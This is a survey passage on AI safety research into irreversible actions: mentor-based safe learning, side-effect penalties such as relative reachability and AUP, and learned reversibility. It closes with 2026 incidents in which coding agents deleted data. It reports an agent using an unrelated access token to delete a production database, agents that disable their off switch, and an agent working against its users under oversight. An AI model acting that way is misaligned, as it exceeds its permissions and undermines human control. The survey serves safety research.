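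Giving up the guarantee may be the sensible choice. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on. The agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that this day will never come. Trying the second action on the first day is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it on day 100 and gets nothing, it believes with a probability of 102/103 that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent stops trying. It may therefore miss the higher reward without ever finding out.

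### Handing the dangerous step to an advisor

An agent can learn which actions are safe from someone who already knows. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor act in its place at any step while it watches. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that they never enter a trap and that in every state they take a best action with a probability above some fixed ε, which can be small.

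The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor's habits. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. Since a sane advisor never enters a trap, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true. At the two doors, the advisor goes left under one hypothesis and right under the other, so no action passes this test. The agent therefore delegates, and the advisor's choice shows which hypothesis is true.

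Kosoy proves that, for an agent that plans about *h* steps ahead, regret grows no faster than *h*^(3/4) and the number of delegations no faster than *h*^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent that looks 10,000 steps ahead loses at most the equivalent of 1,000 steps and delegates at most 10 times. The constants matter because both limits rise with roughly the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, so a list 100 times as long raises them about a thousandfold. The agent also runs a small risk of disaster because it drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, and one of those may be true.

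The agent can outperform its advisor. If an advisor dithers most of the time but takes the best action on one step in fifty, the agent can work out which action that is and take it every time.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that doesn't need a short list of possible worlds, because it considers every computable one. It is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. But Mentee is an idealization that programmers can only approximate. Its guarantee also compares the agent with the mentor starting from whatever situation the agent has reached, so it doesn't rule out an early accident.

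### Acting in familiar situations and asking in others

A finite list of states is a poor description of a world in which the same situation never occurs twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that restriction. In each round the agent sees a situation *x* and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance μ of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these chances, and regret compares the mentor's product with the agent's:

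*R_T* = ∏ μ*ₜ*(*xₜ*, mentor's action) − ∏ μ*ₜ*(*xₜ*, agent's action)

The product makes the standard much stricter. An agent that runs an avoidable risk of 1 in 1,000 in every round has an average shortfall of only 0.001 per round, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the run gets longer. This is possible because the agent knows the length of the run in advance and can be more careful in a longer one.

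The agent never learns how risky its own actions were. It has only the mentor's answers and needs a way to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the agent does what the mentor would do in a different situation, at distance *d* from the current one, its chance of surviving that round differs from the mentor's by at most *L* × *d*, for some constant *L*.

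Even with this assumption, an agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to meet catastrophe in the worst case. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues place all situations on a line and divide it into sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 100 million rounds and a million sections, and the agent asks 100,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 90% of the sections and can only guess there, so it is wrong in about 45 million rounds. With *L* = 1, an average mistake carries a 1 in 4 million risk of catastrophe. Together, these risks leave the agent about one chance in 77,000 of surviving, while the mentor is certain to survive.

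This mentor is impossible to learn from because the right answer can switch at a million places without any pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. For example, if the mentor accepts every load below some weight limit and refuses the rest, the agent only has to find the limit. Learning can still fail if an opponent chooses the loads, because the opponent can always pick one between the heaviest accepted so far and the lightest refused. The proof therefore requires either a class for which no opponent can force more than a fixed number of errors, or situations that are reasonably spread out.

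The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random times it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of the policies that would have chosen differently. In each round it picks a policy according to the weights and checks whether the mentor has ever taken that policy's chosen action in a similar situation. If so, the agent takes the action; otherwise it asks the mentor.

For example, if the mentor accepted a load of 900 kg, the agent may accept 910 kg without asking, but it must ask before accepting 1,500 kg. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check limits how much damage each mistake can do. If *L* is 0.1 and the agent acts only within a distance of 0.01 of an earlier answer, 20 mistakes over the whole run add at most 20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 2% to the risk of catastrophe.

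### From surviving to doing well

An agent that merely survives may not be much use. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to Markov decision processes in which the agent also has to earn rewards, some states are unreachable from others, and there are no resets. They measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor takes the good door and the agent takes the bad one, the agent's regret is nearly as large as the number of steps in the run.

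The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with any standard learner that predicts the mentor's action and receives the right answer after every round. The first reduction limits those answers to a random sample of rounds. The second adds the rule of asking the mentor in unfamiliar situations, which keeps the total added risk of catastrophe close to zero. The third leaves the algorithm unchanged and proves that such an agent also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

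That third step is surprising, because an agent can stay alive without achieving anything. It works because the agent never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization, including "ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone". This means the agent must visit much the same states as the mentor, about as often. The regret in reward is at most *T* + 1 times the bound on the agent's total shortfall in the catastrophe problem. If that bound is 0.03 over a million rounds, and the reward in each round is at most 1, the agent's total reward is at most about 30,000 less than the mentor's.

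Both the regret and the number of questions are sublinear, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient, though possibly extremely slowly. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the limit on questions grows as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). The table illustrates this growth, ignoring constants.

| Numbers that describe a situation | Questions in the first million rounds | Length of run at which the agent asks in 1 round out of 10 |
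|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 rounds |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 316,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10 billion trillion |

The agent has to ask so often because the answers must cover the whole space of situations, which grows exponentially with *n*. Kosoy's limits avoid this growth, but only because the numbers of states and hypotheses are finite. Kosoy's agent also aims for the best possible policy, while this one aims only to match its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that existing data could replace many of the questions, much as a safe action model starts from records of successful plans.

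Computing time is another obstacle. The 2024 algorithm has to keep a weight for every policy in a set that approximates the mentor's class. For an accuracy of 1% and a fairly simple class with a VC dimension of 3 (a standard measure of how varied the class is), the proof's upper bound on the size of this set is 69 billion policies.

### When there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains, which always gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be negative by any amount. The policy's reward is positive in the most typical situation and changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance from there. The agent can therefore limit its loss before it tries anything. At a distance of 3, with *L* = 2, it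 can't lose more than 6.

Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut show that if very unusual situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, a first attempt that ignores distance can have an infinite expected loss.

Caution also has limits. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 rounds, *L* is 1, and every situation is at a distance of 1,000. In one possible world the policy gives a reward of 1 each time, and in another it gives −999. An agent that tries the policy once in the bad world loses 999, and one that never tries it in the good world misses out on 1,000. No algorithm can have sublinear regret in both worlds, because the agent learns nothing by abstaining.

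Between these extremes, learning is possible. Liaw and Plaut's agent follows its policy only within a trusted region around the typical situation, and stops following it wherever the evidence shows that the policy does harm. The region is larger for longer runs, which leave more time to make up for a loss. The agent still makes mistakes, but only ones it can recover from. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, regret is sublinear, though the bound again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This depends on having a harmless way to do nothing, much as SafeRTS needs safe states where the agent can wait.

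### What the agent needs from similarity

The rule of asking in unfamiliar situations is only as good as the agent's measure of familiarity. Plaut and colleagues (2025) give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size would treat two very different cases as alike, and the agent would act when it should ask. The agent needs correct distances to earlier cases, though it doesn't have to know *L* or understand why two cases are similar. Plaut and colleagues compare having these distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. But the assumption of local generalization can't be dropped, because without it catastrophe can be unavoidable even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn.

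Existing methods for detecting when an agent needs help do poorly. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained agents on one set of tasks and tested them on unfamiliar ones, where they could hand control to a simulated expert, with a penalty each time. The 19 environments included mazes, video games and a robot arm. Of 23 methods for deciding when to hand over, none came first in more than three environments. In 10 of the 19, a detector trained to spot unfamiliar inputs did significantly worse than simple scores of the agent's confidence in its next action. Handing over at random, at a rate chosen beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

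Despite that last result, asking for help at random is a bad policy when mistakes are permanent. The benchmark rewards a good balance between performance and how much help the agent uses, but an agent that asks at random in half of all rounds still takes about half of its dangerous steps alone. When Danesh and colleagues trained a handover rule directly on the test tasks, with the expert present, it did substantially better in 10 environments, so better rules exist even if current methods don't find them.

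Agents may also fail to notice danger in situations that look ordinary. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses the mistakes of AI agents on long computer tasks. Of the unsafe actions it found, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. An agent that asked before acting only when it had mentioned a risk would have asked about very few of these actions.

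### What it needs from the mentor

All the guarantees that compare an agent with its mentor depend on how good the mentor is. If the mentor would probably meet catastrophe over a long run, an agent with almost no regret does about as badly. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent.

An agent might instead learn to correct a fallible mentor. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the learner can ask an expert without having to follow the answer, and its regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds. But the proof assumes a fixed limit on the loss in any single round. The learner can then discover the expert's errors one at a time and keep going, which it could not do if one of them were fatal.

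A competent mentor can still be unsafe to imitate if the agent can't observe information the mentor relies on, such as a radio report that a river is low enough to ford. Plaut and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent observes everything relevant. Safe action models similarly depend on records that include every relevant fact.

A mentor who demonstrates what to do may be safer than one who only approves or vetoes the agent's proposals, as people do when a software agent asks for permission. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognize the danger if the agent proposes it.

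Finally, mentors have to answer before the agent must act, and there have to be enough of them. In the easiest case in the table, an agent asks in about 3% of its first million rounds. If 1,000 such agents each made one decision a minute, their mentors would have to answer an average of about 32 questions a minute, around the clock, for nearly two years.

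## Penalizing side effects that cannot be undone

Mentors have limited time, so designers may prefer to build some caution into the agent's objective. Even an agent that acts only on sound plans needs that caution. Suppose a robot must carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the goal is only "the box is at the far wall", a plan that knocks over the vase is sound.

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists side effects among five practical problems in preventing accidents with machine learning. A side effect is a change to the world that the task doesn't require and the stated goal doesn't mention. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible side effect. Amodei and colleagues point out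 that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. They expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a general penalty for changing the environment, called an impact regularizer. Researchers then had to decide how to measure change and what to compare the changed world with.

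### Why a plain penalty on irreversibility fails

The simplest approach is to penalize the agent whenever it can no longer return to its starting state, much as *Leave no Trace* does. This keeps the robot away from the vase, but it fails when the task itself requires an irreversible action. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Unlike a strict ban, a penalty still allows the omelette if the reward is large enough. But breaking the first egg already puts the starting state out of reach, so the penalty is then at its maximum. The agent can go on to break a hundred vases with no further penalty or, in an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), set the kitchen on fire.

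The same thing happens in one of the 2018 test worlds, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where the box stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The agent can push the box back from the right, but then ends up on the other side of it, so the exact starting state isn't restored. The plain penalty is therefore at its maximum for both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one and leaves the box in the corner.

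### Counting the states that are lost

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, depends on how many states the agent has put out of reach. It compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *s′*:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here |*S*| is the number of states, the sum covers every state *x*, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is the highest probability of ever reaching *x* from *s* under any policy. States that become easier to reach count as zero, so they can't make up for losses. A discounted version also accounts for how long it takes to reach each state.

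An agent moves on a grid with two rows of three squares. It starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands between them. The vase breaks if the agent enters its square. The agent can be on any of five squares while the vase is intact and any of six once it is broken, which makes 11 states, all reachable from the start. If the agent walks through the vase, only the six states with a broken vase remain reachable, so *d* = 5/11, or about 0.45. If it goes around through the bottom row, all 11 states remain reachable and *d* = 0.

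The agent's total reward is the task reward minus β × *d*, where the designer chooses β. Suppose each step reduces the task reward by 1 and the agent receives the penalty once. Walking through the vase saves two steps, so the agent walks around it if β is more than 2 × 11/5 = 4.4. With β at 10, the agent would still break eggs to make an omelette for a reward of 50. But *d* is at most 1, so a single penalty is at most 10, and the agent would also burn down the kitchen for a reward of 50 if it had no less destructive way to earn it.

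Relative reachability solves the box problem because a box in a corner puts more states out of reach than a box pushed to the right. But the measure does not grow in proportion to the damage. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, each either intact or broken, and nothing else can change. The room has 2^100 possible states, and breaking *k* vases leaves 2^(100−*k*) of them reachable, so the measure is 1 − 2^−*k*.

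| Vases broken | Plain irreversibility | Relative reachability | Average over one goal per vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | Almost exactly 1 | 1 |

An agent that has broken ten vases therefore has almost no reason to spare the other ninety. The last column averages over 100 goals, each requiring one particular vase to be intact, which avoids this problem. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback.

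The exact measure also takes too much computation for anything larger than a small grid, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. The grid with the vase has 121 pairs of states, but a world with a million states has a trillion.

### Compared with what?

The result also depends on the baseline. Researchers have tried three, and each can lead the agent to do something its designers don't want.

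| Baseline | What the agent's effects are compared with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | The agent prevents changes made by others |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the good its task has done |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores delayed harm that it could still prevent |

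With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalized for every irreversible change, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a model of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. With relative reachability and this baseline, it took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would have been an irreversible change.

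The inaction baseline removes this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates another when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps being penalized for it. In the tests, agents with a discounted penalty took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back, a behavior called offsetting. Undiscounted relative reachability did not cause offsetting, because the agent could always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off incurred no penalty.

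Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for each effect and gains nothing by reversing the effect later. On its own, this comparison misses delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, both with and without its latest action, and compare the two futures.

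Krakovna and colleagues (2020) illustrate a remaining gap with an agent that has to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the penalty is based on a prediction that assumes it then does nothing. Once it is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the penalty, so the agent leaves the door open.

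The 2018 paper favours the stepwise baseline. The 2020 paper recommends a baseline in which the agent has done nothing from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door but brings back offsetting. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that offsetting is good when it reverses a step taken only as a means, such as opening the door, and bad when it reverses the purpose of the task, such as saving the vase. An agent can't tell these cases apart unless it knows why somebody gave it the task.

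Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it has a reason not to undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear end, and that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore other side effects. The agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it keeps earning rewards after finishing.

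Doing nothing is a poor baseline when it is dangerous. If a car's driving system does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. The penalty compares the agent's effects with that crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. A baseline such as "stay on the road" would work better, but a designer would have to write it specifically for driving, and a general penalty was meant to avoid such work.

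### Preserving the ability to do other things

A vase matters because somebody may want to use it later. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) therefore derive the penalty from future tasks. Their agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete a task that somebody might set next in the same world. A reward for reversibility is the special case in which the only possible next task is to restore the starting state. A future task counts only to the extent that the agent could also have completed it after doing nothing, which is meant to keep the agent from taking the customer's sushi. In a world without chance, this leads to the same behaviour as relative reachability.

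Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with arbitrary objectives. The attainable utility of an objective is the most reward the agent could expect to earn if it pursued that objective from now on. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes any change in this value for a set of *n* auxiliary objectives. In a later version of the formula, the agent's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

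*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

where *R* is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing, *Qᵢ* is the attainable utility of auxiliary objective *i* after the action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose there are four auxiliary objectives. Breaking the vase lowers the value of "arrange flowers" from 0.9 to 0, raises "cross the room quickly" from 0.8 to 0.9 and leaves the other two unchanged. The penalty is λ × (0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.25λ.

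Turner and colleagues penalize gains in what an agent can achieve, as well as losses, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. If people are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch lets it achieve more than doing nothing would, so a penalty that counts only losses permits this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing all change also discourages desirable changes more than penalizing only losses does.

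Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, where the agent could jam a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet already moving towards a person. AUP avoided all five. Relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses, disabled the switch and put the vase back. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to those two design choices, and they expect relative reachability to pass every test if it uses AUP's baseline and penalizes all change, as AUP does.

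A version of AUP without a model of the world also disabled the switch. It compared acting with waiting only at the next moment, when an agent that had waited could still disable the switch, so waiting seemed to lose almost nothing. The penalty was 1, but comparing with the eventual shutdown would have made it 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the experiments' discount factor of γ = 0.996.

The auxiliary objectives were random, and five were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues attribute this to correlation between objectives. An action that ruins one often ruins many others, so even an arbitrary sample includes some that it ruins. The designer therefore doesn't have to know which objective will turn out to matter, but still has to set λ carefully. When λ was above 1, the agent never entered the goal, because doing so ended the run and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, and the resulting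 penalty was greater than the reward.

### Results in SafeLife

Those grid worlds have a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, but it can easily damage green patterns that the task doesn't mention. The first agents trained on it earned high rewards but caused large side effects.

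Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used AUP there with a single auxiliary objective in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each observation into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from each state. The table compares the result with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been without the agent.

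| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Task reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

With a cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in two of the three tasks where little changed on its own. But it earned less reward in all three, and where cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

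AUP's results are good for a method given no information about green cells, but they don't guarantee that it will avoid side effects. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase as they added levels. With a high enough λ, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also restrains only the behavior the agent has learned, so, as with learned resets, the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

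### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Both measures need estimates of what the agent can still reach or achieve. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2021) uses a signal that is easier to obtain. The method trains a classifier to predict which of two observations from a record of the agent's behaviour came first. If the agent often moves back and forth between two squares, the classifier can do no better than chance. But it can learn that an intact vase comes before a broken one, because that order never reverses. When the classifier is confident about the order, an irreversible action probably lies between the two observations. The record contains the true order, so no one has to label the data.

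Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimate to penalize apparently irreversible steps during exploration, and separately to reject any action whose estimate crosses a threshold. In CartPole, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart. A pole that has tipped too far can't recover, so the agent can learn from the order of events which pushes lead to a fall. It learned to keep the pole upright without any task reward. In Turf, another small world, walking on the grass spoils it, and rejecting irreversible actions eliminated this damage. In Sokoban, the penalty helped an ordinary learning algorithm avoid pushes that make the puzzle unsolvable.

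The estimate reflects how the agent has behaved as well as what is possible. If a truck in the records always drives from A to B and never back, A always comes first and the drive looks irreversible. If a clock is visible, the classifier can read the order from it, even if nothing else has changed. *Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies two more weaknesses. The method compares only observations within a fixed window of time, so it can misjudge actions that take a long time to reverse. It also applies a single threshold, which designers have to adjust for each new environment. A strict threshold blocks harmless actions, while a loose one allows damage.

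*Learning to Undo* instead estimates how reversible an action is from what happens within a chosen number of steps afterwards, and restores an earlier state after a bad action. This works where the state can be saved and restored, as in a simulation, but it can't repair physical damage such as a broken vase.

### Asking which features may change

A person can say directly which changes are acceptable. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe each state by features, such as the position of a box or whether a carpet is clean. The agent knows that it may change some features, such as its own location, and must not change others. It can ask the user about the rest, and until the user answers, it assumes it must not change them, much as a safe action model excludes any action not yet shown to be applicable.

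In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes go through a closed door, and some of those also require moving a box that may contain something fragile. To decide what to ask about, the robot first plans as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature, and finds the route over the carpet. It then rules out the carpet and plans again, which adds the door and a box to the list of features. It repeats this until no new features appear. The final list has four features. It leaves out another door and box that no best route would disturb, so the robot never needs to ask about them. Four features have 16 possible combinations of permissions, but a shortcut lets the robot skip planning for 11 of them.

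If the robot can ask the user only one question, it picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret, which is how much better it could have done by asking something else. Suppose a route already known to be safe takes 20 minutes, the carpet route takes 5 and the door route takes 12. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden and the door would have been allowed, which wastes 8 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is forbidden and the carpet would have been allowed, which wastes 15 minutes, so it should ask about the carpet.

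A badly chosen question wastes time but doesn't make the robot less safe, because the robot still changes only what the user has allowed. The main limit is computation, since 20 relevant features can require about a million plans in the worst case. The experiments used a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers robots that start without a route they know to be safe. They try to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before they either find a safe route or prove that none exists.

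The user's answers can also be wrong. Someone may agree to a door being left open and forget that the cat will escape. Zhang and colleagues mention that permission for one feature may depend on another. For example, inner doors may be allowed to stay open only while the outer door is closed. Handling such conditions requires more plans and more complicated questions.

### From grid worlds to language models

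Earlier experiments used grids, SafeLife and CartPole. Agents built on language models work with files, websites and other software, where nobody can list the states or compute the exact value of an objective. Recent researchers still compare an action with a cautious default, but they measure the difference in other ways.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's auxiliary objectives with a group of overseers, such as smaller language models. Each overseer scores both the proposed action and a default action, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences between these scores, multiplied by λ. Instead of fixing λ in advance, the method adjusts it after every action:

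λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 1%, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.99η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01η, so it takes 99 harmless actions to cancel one fully harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average harm settles at or below the target α if enough caution eventually prevents harm. In a modified test of software repair, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that was deliberately working against its users. In text-based games, the method greatly reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward. Violation rates in both tests came close to the targets.

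This solves the problem of choosing λ, but the guarantee suits repairable mistakes better than permanent ones. An agent with a target of 1% may take 100 fully harmful actions in 10,000 and still meet its target, even if each one destroys something irreplaceable. The agent also becomes more cautious only after it observes harm.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training small tool-using models on examples of what not to do, and describes side-effect penalties and learned reversibility as precursors to this work. In tests where the request was ambiguous, none of the trained models learned to ask the user which contact they meant.

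### It depends on how the state is described

Every measure in this literature depends on what the designer includes in the state. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which counts as constant if the state records only that it is on and as always changing if the state records the position of its blades.

The level of detail in the state description can even reverse the ranking of two losses. Suppose a room contains a vase, which is intact or broken, and a curtain with 100 possible positions, giving 200 states. Breaking the vase makes half of them unreachable, while gluing the curtain in place makes 99% unreachable, so relative reachability penalizes gluing the curtain nearly twice as heavily. If the description of the same room records the curtain only as open or closed, the two losses are equal.

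A penalty that tracks too much detail can also stop the agent from acting. In a chaotic environment, almost any movement eventually changes details such as the exact weather. Lindner and colleagues warn that if the penalty counts all these differences, the agent either does nothing or needs such a small λ that real damage goes unpunished. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. Using broader features helps only partly, because small disturbances can grow until they affect those too.

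An agent that checks whether it has returned to its starting state can miss harm if its description of that state has too little detail. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, link side effects to the fact that any model of a complex world leaves something out. Omissions can be subtle. In the test worlds of *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), merely reading a piece of information can permanently remove an option the agent needs later. Recent evaluations of tool use, by contrast, focus on calls that change something and treat reading as wasted effort at most.

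### Which losses matter

Even a complete description doesn't show what people care about. Relative reachability with equal weights gives the same penalty for breaking a cheap mug and a priceless vase, since each is either intact or broken. Without discounting, it also ignores harm that someone can repair. A robot that empties every drawer onto the floor gets no penalty if every state is still reachable, even if its owner has to spend the afternoon tidying up. Discounting adds a small penalty for the extra time, but that time doesn't measure how annoyed the owner is.

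Some side effects are good. If a delivery robot passes a smouldering cigarette and puts it out, it prevents a house fire. AUP penalizes the robot because the house's survival changes what the robot can achieve. Relative reachability doesn't penalize it, but gives it no reason to help either. Amodei and colleagues observe that an agent need not avoid a side effect everyone likes, and that designers really want it to avoid harming other people's interests.

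Any way of separating good changes from bad ones needs information about people's values, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues describe one way to get this information, a method by Rohin Shah and others that infers preferences from the state of the world when the agent arrives. If a vase is still intact in a busy room, people have probably been walking around it, so the agent should too. But the method can't be used to infer a preference that has left no mark on the room, such as a wish that nobody read the letters on the desk.

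## Irreversible actions by AI software agents

Agents built on language models can write programs, edit files, manage databases and send email. Most of them act and replan, much as FF-Replan does. This works when a program fails a test, because the agent can read the error message and correct the code with little time lost, but replanning can't restore the data if the agent has deleted the only copy of a database.

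These agents also lack the kind of action model a planner uses. They rely on short written descriptions of their tools and on what they learned in training, neither of which reliably lists everything a command will change.

### Three incidents from 2026

On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file, which Crane had created for managing web domains, and used the token to request the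 deletion, which took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour, but this account fits the events. In planning terms, the agent relied on a false transition, a wrong assumption about what an action would do.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf that its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but requests from programs took effect immediately. Crane found that the backups were also gone and restored a three-month-old copy. The next day, people came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway, which also keeps offsite backups for disasters, then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent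 that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April.

This case is well established because the customer and the host both published accounts that quote the same command. But Crane writes that every token gave full access, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but that Railway had not made the choice clear. Neither Crane nor the agent could undo the deletion, but Railway could, so an action can be irreversible for one party and not for another.

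The evidence for the September incident is much weaker. A developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, one of the agent's jobs was to rebuild a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one.

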